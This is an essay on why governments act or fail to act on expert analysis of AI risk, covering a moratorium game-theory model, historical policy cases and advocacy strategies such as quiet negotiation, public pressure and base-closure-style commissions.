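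*A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* (2014), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, retells the early history of the atomic bomb as a story about a future country called Nacirema, which stands for America. Its scientists build a powerful new technology, and the government hurriedly uses it abroad, killing hundreds of thousands of people. A rival in the East will soon have it too. A famous genius, who stands for the mathematician John von Neumann, proposes an ultimatum under which the rival must accept inspections or be destroyed. Politicians see no benefit to themselves and do nothing, and the rival builds the technology in half the time that experts had predicted. Gwern reveals that these events are in the past only after telling the story.

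Gwern argues that this should have been an easy case, because the danger was proven, the experts were eminent and there were years to act. If politicians failed then, he sees little reason to expect them to do better with AI.

Several readers replied that the politicians had been right to reject the ultimatum. To enforce it, the United States would have needed inspectors in every research institute in the world and a willingness to destroy any country that refused, for as long as nuclear weapons remained dangerous. Stalin might also have called the bluff. Gwern answered that inspectors could have concentrated on a few bottlenecks, such as uranium ore. He also objected to treating the world's survival as evidence for inaction, because nobody would be around to discuss it if the Cold War had ended in disaster.

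The disagreement depends on a probability nobody knows. Suppose the ultimatum had a 50% chance of starting a war that killed 10 million people, and would otherwise have ended the danger for good. Suppose the arms race that followed could have led to a war that killed 500 million. The ultimatum would then have been the better choice if the chance of the larger war was above 1%. If the ultimatum would have removed only a tenth of the danger, that chance would have to be above 10%.

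The parable also gets some of the history wrong, since the American government did more than drift. It proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and in 1950 its planners considered a preventive war against the Soviet Union and rejected it in a strategy paper known as NSC-68. Its refusal to follow a few scientists' advice to threaten mass destruction is therefore poor evidence that politicians ignore analysis. Gwern's question about who would have gained from acting is more useful, because it also applies to other cases.

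### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on developing superintelligence can serve each country's own interest. Most sceptics of a moratorium think that any country that pauses will lose to one that doesn't. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

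In their model, two countries each choose whether to pause or to race. Racing makes a country more likely to win but adds a 15% chance that the winner's system escapes control. If the system stays under control, the winner receives a payoff of 1 and the loser receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when *W* = 1. If control is lost, both countries receive −*C*, where *C* is the harm from the catastrophe relative to the value of winning. The model also includes σ, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. A lead in capability matters less when σ is large.

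Racing helps more when σ is small. The model expresses the gain in speed as *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, where *s* is the chance that a racing winner stays in control, here 0.85. If *P* is the rival's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, then a country does better to pause alongside a pausing rival when

*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *P* − 1,

and to pause even though its rival is racing when

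*C* ≥ *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × *P* − 1.

For two equal countries with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. If both governments think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, they race. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, the outcome depends on trust. With *C* = 5, for example, a country's payoffs are:

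| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| It races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

A country that breaks a mutual pause lowers its payoff from 0.50 to 0.08, and one that leaves a mutual race on its own lowers its payoff from −0.33 to −0.43. Both countries would prefer the pause, but they need some way of reaching it together.

The gap between the countries also matters. If one is far ahead (by three times σ), the leader will pause at almost any value of *C*, the harm from a catastrophe, but the other will keep racing until *C* is above about 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion", and it is what opponents of a unilateral pause fear.

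The argument is valid and corrects the common claim that racing must always be the selfish choice, but its conclusion depends heavily on what governments believe about the danger. If racing gives the same advantage in speed but a government believes it carries a 1% risk rather than 15%, the first threshold rises from 1.6 to about 38, and the second to about 171. A government that thinks extinction is infinitely bad would still pause, but one that expects a serious, recoverable accident would not.

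Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger of AI. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and the new safety institutes. These are weak indicators of what a government would sacrifice. President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" four months after the paper appeared.

Two-level politics is the mechanism most likely to invalidate the model's result. The model treats each country as one rational player, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a party facing an election every four years may do what is bad for the country in the long run. Suppose that *C*, the cost of losing control, is truly 5, which is enough to sustain a mutual pause, but a president gives it only a fifth of its weight because she expects any disaster to come after she has left office. She then acts as though *C* were 1 and races. She may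 well give it more than a fifth, since an extinction would kill her even after she left office. But a pause would hurt her immediately, through lost investment and attacks from her opponents.

### Comparing the cases

The table below compares the main historical cases. Its third and fourth columns describe what a leader stood to gain by following the analysis and what people with the power to resist stood to lose.

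| Case | Analysis available | Political reward for following it | Cost to powerful interests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Experts favoured international ownership of dangerous plants | Low; senators distrusted Moscow | High in both countries | Plan altered; no treaty |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Scientific advisers opposed it | Negative | High for the armed services | Built |
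| Missile build-up, 1961 | Satellites showed no missile gap | Negative after Kennedy's campaign | High for the air force | Expanded |
| Sentinel, 1967 | Science advisers saw no need for it | Negative before an election | High for the Joint Chiefs and their allies | Approved |
| Slow nuclear proliferation, from 1965 | Gilpatric committee urged strict limits | Moderate | Low for the superpowers, high for others | Few new nuclear powers |
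| American biological weapons, 1969 | Review found little need for them | Moderate | Low | Renounced |
| Soviet biological weapons, from the 1970s | Little independent analysis | None | High for several ministries | Expanded |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Supported ordering vaccine, less clearly giving it to everyone | High, as protection from blame | Low | About 45 million vaccinated; no pandemic |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Benefits far above costs | High after the ozone hole | Low in America, higher in Europe | Treaty |
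| Large asteroids, 1998 | Very cheap protection | Low | Almost none | Target met |
| Smaller asteroids, 2005 | Benefits above costs | Low | Moderate for other space missions | Deadline missed |
| Iraq, 2003 | Agencies overstated weak evidence | Low for urging delay | High for officials who wanted war | Invasion |
| German reactors, 2011 | Safety commission found German plants better protected than Fukushima | Negative | Low; the owners wanted to keep them | Closed |
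| Risky virus research, 2014–2026 | Known danger of accidents; size disputed | Low, then high among Republicans | Low outside science | Federal funding ban in 2026 |

In the clearest cases of governments following the analysis, powerful interests at home had little to lose. The German reactors show that this was not enough by itself, and the asteroid survey suggests that a large political reward isn't always necessary. But several entries in the table are debatable, and anyone filling it in already knows the outcomes. DuPont's losses, for example, would have looked high in 1975, but they are easy to call low now because the treaty passed.

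The choice of cases also biases estimates of how often governments follow good analysis. Historians and campaigners remember spectacular failures and a few celebrated successes. Suppose governments followed good analysis in 600 of 1,000 decisions, and writers covered one in ten of the failures but only one in a hundred of the successes. Readers would hear of 40 failures and 6 successes, and would conclude that governments follow good analysis 13% of the time when the true figure is 60%. Someone who collects only success stories will overestimate the figure.

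Prevention is especially easy to leave out of a history of catastrophes. Before 1 January 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting computers that stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Very little went wrong, which some people credit to the preparation. Others think the money was wasted, since countries that had done much less also had few problems.

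Hindsight affects how people judge even the famous cases. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. President Ford also acted on uncertain evidence when he ordered vaccinations for swine flu. Both decisions were defensible at the time, but people now praise the diplomats and mock the vaccination programme because later research confirmed the danger from CFCs, while the feared swine flu epidemic never came. A fairer study would start with a complete set of warnings, such as every report that one scientific advisory body sent to a government over 20 years, and trace what officials did about each one.

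## What people who accept the argument propose

People who want governments to act on AI have to act before such a study is done. Many of them accept that good analysis seldom changes what a government does by itself, but they disagree about what to do instead. Some want to keep technical questions away from voters, some want to stir voters up, some write plans for the next crisis, and some look for procedures that politicians can't easily manipulate.

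### Keeping technical questions quiet

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues against drawing public attention to AI. In *Seductive Salience*, he predicts that AI politics "will be about politics, not AI", whereas many advocates assume that once voters care about AI, politicians will find out what they think about it and act accordingly. Leicht expects that once job losses become prominent, people will blame AI for unemployment whatever its cause, and politicians will fit AI into arguments they were already making. The fate of a safety bill would then depend on prices, the president's popularity and whatever else is in the news. Leicht thinks attention makes policy volatile because all of these can change within months while the danger stays the same.

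Leicht still wants public attention on some subjects. Large payments to workers who lose their jobs would never pass without public demand. Attention also makes it easier to block a policy. The opponents of the 2025 ban on state AI laws ranged from Nashville artists to people who fear extinction, and they only had to agree to oppose it, whereas people writing a law must agree on its details. Leicht wants frontier safety rules and treaties handled quietly because a slightly wrong version could do harm. Heavy-handed rules might, for example, lead companies to use their best models only internally, where the public has less influence over them. He suggests that the industry and its critics should both spend money persuading politicians to talk about something else for a while.

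Leicht's main example of what to avoid is the halt to data centres that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed. Safety advocates had helped interest them in AI, and the result was a bill that Leicht considers incoherent and almost certain to fail. He would rather have given them workable ideas about labour and redistribution before they went looking for ideas themselves.

This advice shuts out the public, at least for a time, and Leicht admits that this objection troubles him. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to work out a solution during their term, and that voters can then judge the record. He would give the representatives until the next presidential election.

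Voters can judge legislators' work only if there is a public record of it. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, describe nine private forums on AI that Chuck Schumer held as Senate majority leader. Technology executives got extraordinary access to senators, and the Senate never released a full record. The report that followed emphasised funding for AI and contained little about safeguards. Several bipartisan bills then failed, which Hickok and Rotenberg attribute partly to the secrecy, although Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Legislators could avoid much of this by publishing drafts and minutes without campaigning on them.

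A harder problem is that companies have little reason to compromise on an issue nobody is paying attention to. Leicht replies that they should settle now because populists will impose something worse later. His quiet bargain therefore depends on other people keeping that threat credible.

### What the elections change

Leicht wrote before the elections of November 2026, when data centres became a national issue and Democrats won both houses of Congress. It is now too late to keep AI as a whole out of politics. Even before the vote, the head of a technology policy group described the kind of debate Leicht had predicted, saying that opponents were labelling narrow preemption proposals "a gift to big tech" before anyone had seriously discussed their scope, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026).

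In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) agrees that AI did not decide the elections, but thinks the Democrats' large majorities leave them with much less need to compromise. He expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models.

The seat count only partly supports him. According to Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. They need 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, the delaying tactic that blocks most bills, so four Republicans would be enough. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 House Republicans. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill after such a defeat. If he won't, Democrats will have to bargain with Republicans or attach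 AI measures to must-pass bills, such as the annual defence bill. Leicht's advice still suits such work, because few voters follow the clauses of a defence bill.

### Raising public pressure

Others think the field has been too quiet already. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that extra effort now does more good in advocacy than in research, because experts already know of many cheap safety measures that companies and governments have yet to adopt. In 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission as civil society did. The author would judge work on AI governance by how many minds it changes. One meeting with a minister achieves very little, so officials need to hear the same warning many times from people who don't work together. The author runs a think tank that does this kind of work and acknowledges the conflict of interest.

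This argument assumes that officials neglect the danger mainly because they don't understand it. The Danish experiments give some reason to doubt this, because more evidence did little to help councillors who disliked the answer. But those councillors had taken sides on private schools years earlier, whereas few ministers have a settled position on losing control of AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) for an international ban, because a superintelligent system built anywhere could kill people everywhere. He contrasts this with climate change, where stopping one coal-fired power plant slightly reduces warming. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the lives, and if one company closed, its rivals would buy its chips. He concludes that a ban has to cover every country. He would gather the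 specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, and he says governments must be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy fails. He rejects violence by individuals because, like closing one company, it would not stop the research, and it would also harm the cause.

Yudkowsky cites the limits on nuclear proliferation as evidence that such a regime is possible without a world dictatorship. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the superpowers kept their own weapons while restricting everyone else's, whereas his treaty would bind the leading AI countries first. He is also too dismissive of partial measures. If it takes ten years to learn how to control a superintelligent system, a law that delays the building of one from year eight to year eleven could matter a great deal.

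In *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, Kuperman replies that no such law will pass unless politicians fear losing their seats over it. He notes that most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, yet it remains illegal under federal law, and that since 1999 more Americans have opposed the embargo on Cuba than supported it. These cases show that popularity is not enough, but they don't show that electoral pressure would be enough, since marijuana campaigners have worked hard at elections too.

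The main risk of public pressure is that it produces a policy aimed at the wrong harm. Suppose a federal AI law has a 20% chance of passing, and a law that passes has a 50% chance of addressing the loss of human control. A campaign about electricity bills raises the chance of a law to 50%, but lowers the chance that the law addresses loss of control to 10%. The overall chance of the law that the campaigners wanted falls from 10% to 5%, although they would probably think they were succeeding. The November votes against data centres fit this pattern so far.

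Advocates can sometimes help correct a policy proposal that misses part of the risk. When people proposing a national halt to data centres asked Yudkowsky for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from another country. They later added a ban on exporting chips to countries without similar rules. He thinks his comment may have influenced this change, but he can't be sure.

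### Having a plan ready

Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, would keep working whether or not governments are interested. Persuasion is one of the three approaches she proposes. While interest is low, she would also look for measures that reduce the risks from AI and serve goals that ministers already have. She insists that the measures must genuinely serve those goals. For example, using AI to develop vaccines suits a government that wants innovation and would help against an engineered virus. A team that tests AI models can also tell ministers which technologies are becoming useful. Preparing for a large cyberattack on essential services makes sense whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction.

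Her third path is to write regulation that cannot pass today and keep it ready until an incident or a startling new capability changes politicians' minds. This relies on Kingdon's idea of policy windows. Wiblin's plan for the new Congress is an example. It starts with measures that might win large majorities in both parties, such as making companies protect their models from Chinese theft and enforcing the law against chip smuggling.

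Serving a government's existing goals can also backfire, as Leicht described in an earlier essay, *The Real Sycophancy Problem*. After Trump returned to office, many AI policy groups began talking about beating China. The administration then used the same language to justify scrapping limits on chip exports and selling large amounts of computing power to the Middle East, both of which most of those groups opposed. Leicht also warned that Democrats would remember who had changed sides. Groups that now rush to sound like Democrats face the same problem with Republicans.

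Plans also go out of date. Suppose a bill covers every model trained with at least as much computing power as today's largest, and the largest training runs grow fourfold each year. After three years the threshold is 1/64 of the largest run, and the bill may cover dozens of models its drafters never had in mind. Someone therefore has to revise a plan for a policy window every year, with no assurance that the window will open.

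When a political opportunity does open, the government may adopt the plan and carry it out badly, as the Bush administration did in Iraq. Drafting a law is easier than preparing to carry it out. An agency that must approve AI models within months also needs people who can test them, secure computers and a way to settle disputes with developers. If it has none of these, it will either approve everything or block everything. Advocates could reduce the risk by rehearsing the work with officials beforehand. They could also have the law expire unless Congress renews it, although this gives opponents a second chance to end a law that is working.

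### Taking decisions out of daily politics

The fourth strategy is for elected politicians to bind themselves in advance, on the assumption that the pressures on them will be too strong to resist when they have to decide. Many countries let a central bank set interest rates, for example, because ministers are tempted to cut rates before an election.

An expert agency for AI would work similarly, but it would be only as independent as politicians allowed. The American AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that legislators will ask how recent changes in its leadership and staff have affected its independence. A legal guarantee of independence may not help much. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although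 a 1914 law allows a president to remove them only for specific causes such as neglect of duty. An AI agency would also have to hire many of its experts from the companies it oversees.

A trigger written into law sets the government's response before anyone knows whom that response will hurt. A law might suspend any AI model that causes more than a set number of deaths. Such a threshold is fairly easy to verify, but it depends on actual harm, so the government would act only after a disaster, which is too late for the worst ones.

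A trigger based on tests could act earlier, but it would also produce false alarms. Suppose 10 of 200 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. It would flag 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the companies it stops would have a fair complaint, and they will take it to Congress. Legislators can always change a trigger that hurts, as they did with the automatic spending cuts Congress passed in 1985 to reduce the budget deficit. Congress relaxed the deficit targets two years later and replaced the system in 1990.

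### The base-closure commissions

The best-known success of this strategy is the closing of American military bases. Closing an unneeded base saves everyone a little money but eliminates thousands of jobs in one district. Suppose 100 districts each have a base, and 30 of the bases are unnecessary. Each closure costs the local district 10 and saves the country 20, or 0.2 per district. If Congress votes on one base at a time, the local representative fights hard to keep it, and her colleagues each give up 0.2 to help her because they may need her vote next year. If Congress votes on all 30 together, every district saves 6. The 70 districts that keep their bases gain the full 6, and the 30 that lose one are down 4 on balance, so the package passes.

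In 1977 Congress made it harder to close military bases, and the Pentagon closed almost no major ones for about a decade. Congress tried a commission in 1988 and wrote a fuller procedure into law in 1990. Under that procedure, the defense secretary used published criteria to draw up a list of bases to close. An independent commission held hearings, visited bases and could change the list. The president then had to accept or reject the whole list, and could send it back once. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the entire list within 45 days. Members could not amend the list to save a single base, but they could vote against it and tell their voters they had fought, while relying on others to let it through. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against stopping the last list. The five rounds of closures shut more than 350 installations.

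Politics still had some influence. In 1995 President Clinton accepted a list that closed large air force depots in California and Texas, two states that mattered for his re-election, but he arranged for private contractors to keep many of the jobs there. Republicans accused him of breaking the bargain, and Congress refused to approve another round of closures for years.

Part of this procedure could carry over to frontier AI. Each year, a commission might propose a set of testing standards that would take effect unless Congress rejected the whole set. Nobody could add an unrelated clause about data centres or remove a test that one company disliked. Members who feared losing donors from the industry could vote against the standards and still let them take effect.

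But regulating AI differs greatly from closing bases. By the end of the Cold War most politicians agreed that the country had too many bases, so the commission only had to decide which ones to close. Politicians have not reached similar agreement that AI companies should slow down or submit to compulsory tests. The losses from closures were also spread over many districts, none of which could defeat the others. The costs of AI rules would fall on a few very rich companies, which would fight the law creating the commission. A 2010 health law set up a similar board, whose proposals to limit the cost of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, would have taken effect unless Congress acted. Doctors' groups and Republicans attacked the board, no president ever appointed a member, and Congress abolished it in 2018.

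### Where the strategies collide

Quiet negotiation and public pressure use the same people and money for opposite purposes. An organisation can hardly present itself to Republican staff as a neutral expert while paying for advertisements against the politicians they work for. But the two approaches can help each other if different groups pursue them, since companies are more likely to accept a moderate bill when a harsher one looks possible.

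Public pressure is also hard to combine with insulated decisions. A base-closure list survives partly because most voters ignore it. Voters who had just forced Congress to act on AI might resent handing the subject to a commission they can't remove, and a company that wanted to weaken the commission could appeal to that resentment.

Whittlestone's search for shared goals can conflict with speaking plainly. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the book website If Anyone Builds It, argues that people who fear superintelligence but talk about jobs or water instead are being dishonest, and that audiences notice. Whittlestone partly answers this criticism by requiring that the shared purpose be genuine. Even then, a minister who funds a testing team to promote innovation may close the team when it recommends delaying a product.

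Modest plans could also undermine a campaign for a treaty. If symbolic laws placate the public, as Edelman argued, a bill that requires companies to report incidents might satisfy many of the voters whose anger is needed to pass a ban. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger therefore has reason to oppose such a bill, while someone who thinks a treaty is out of reach would welcome it.

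Triggers and prepared plans conflict after a disaster. A trigger carries out what legislators agreed on in calmer times, while a policy window lets whoever is best prepared replace that with their own plan. A trigger would have been some protection against a faction like the one that wanted war with Iraq, but it would equally obstruct a group that had spent years preparing a better plan.
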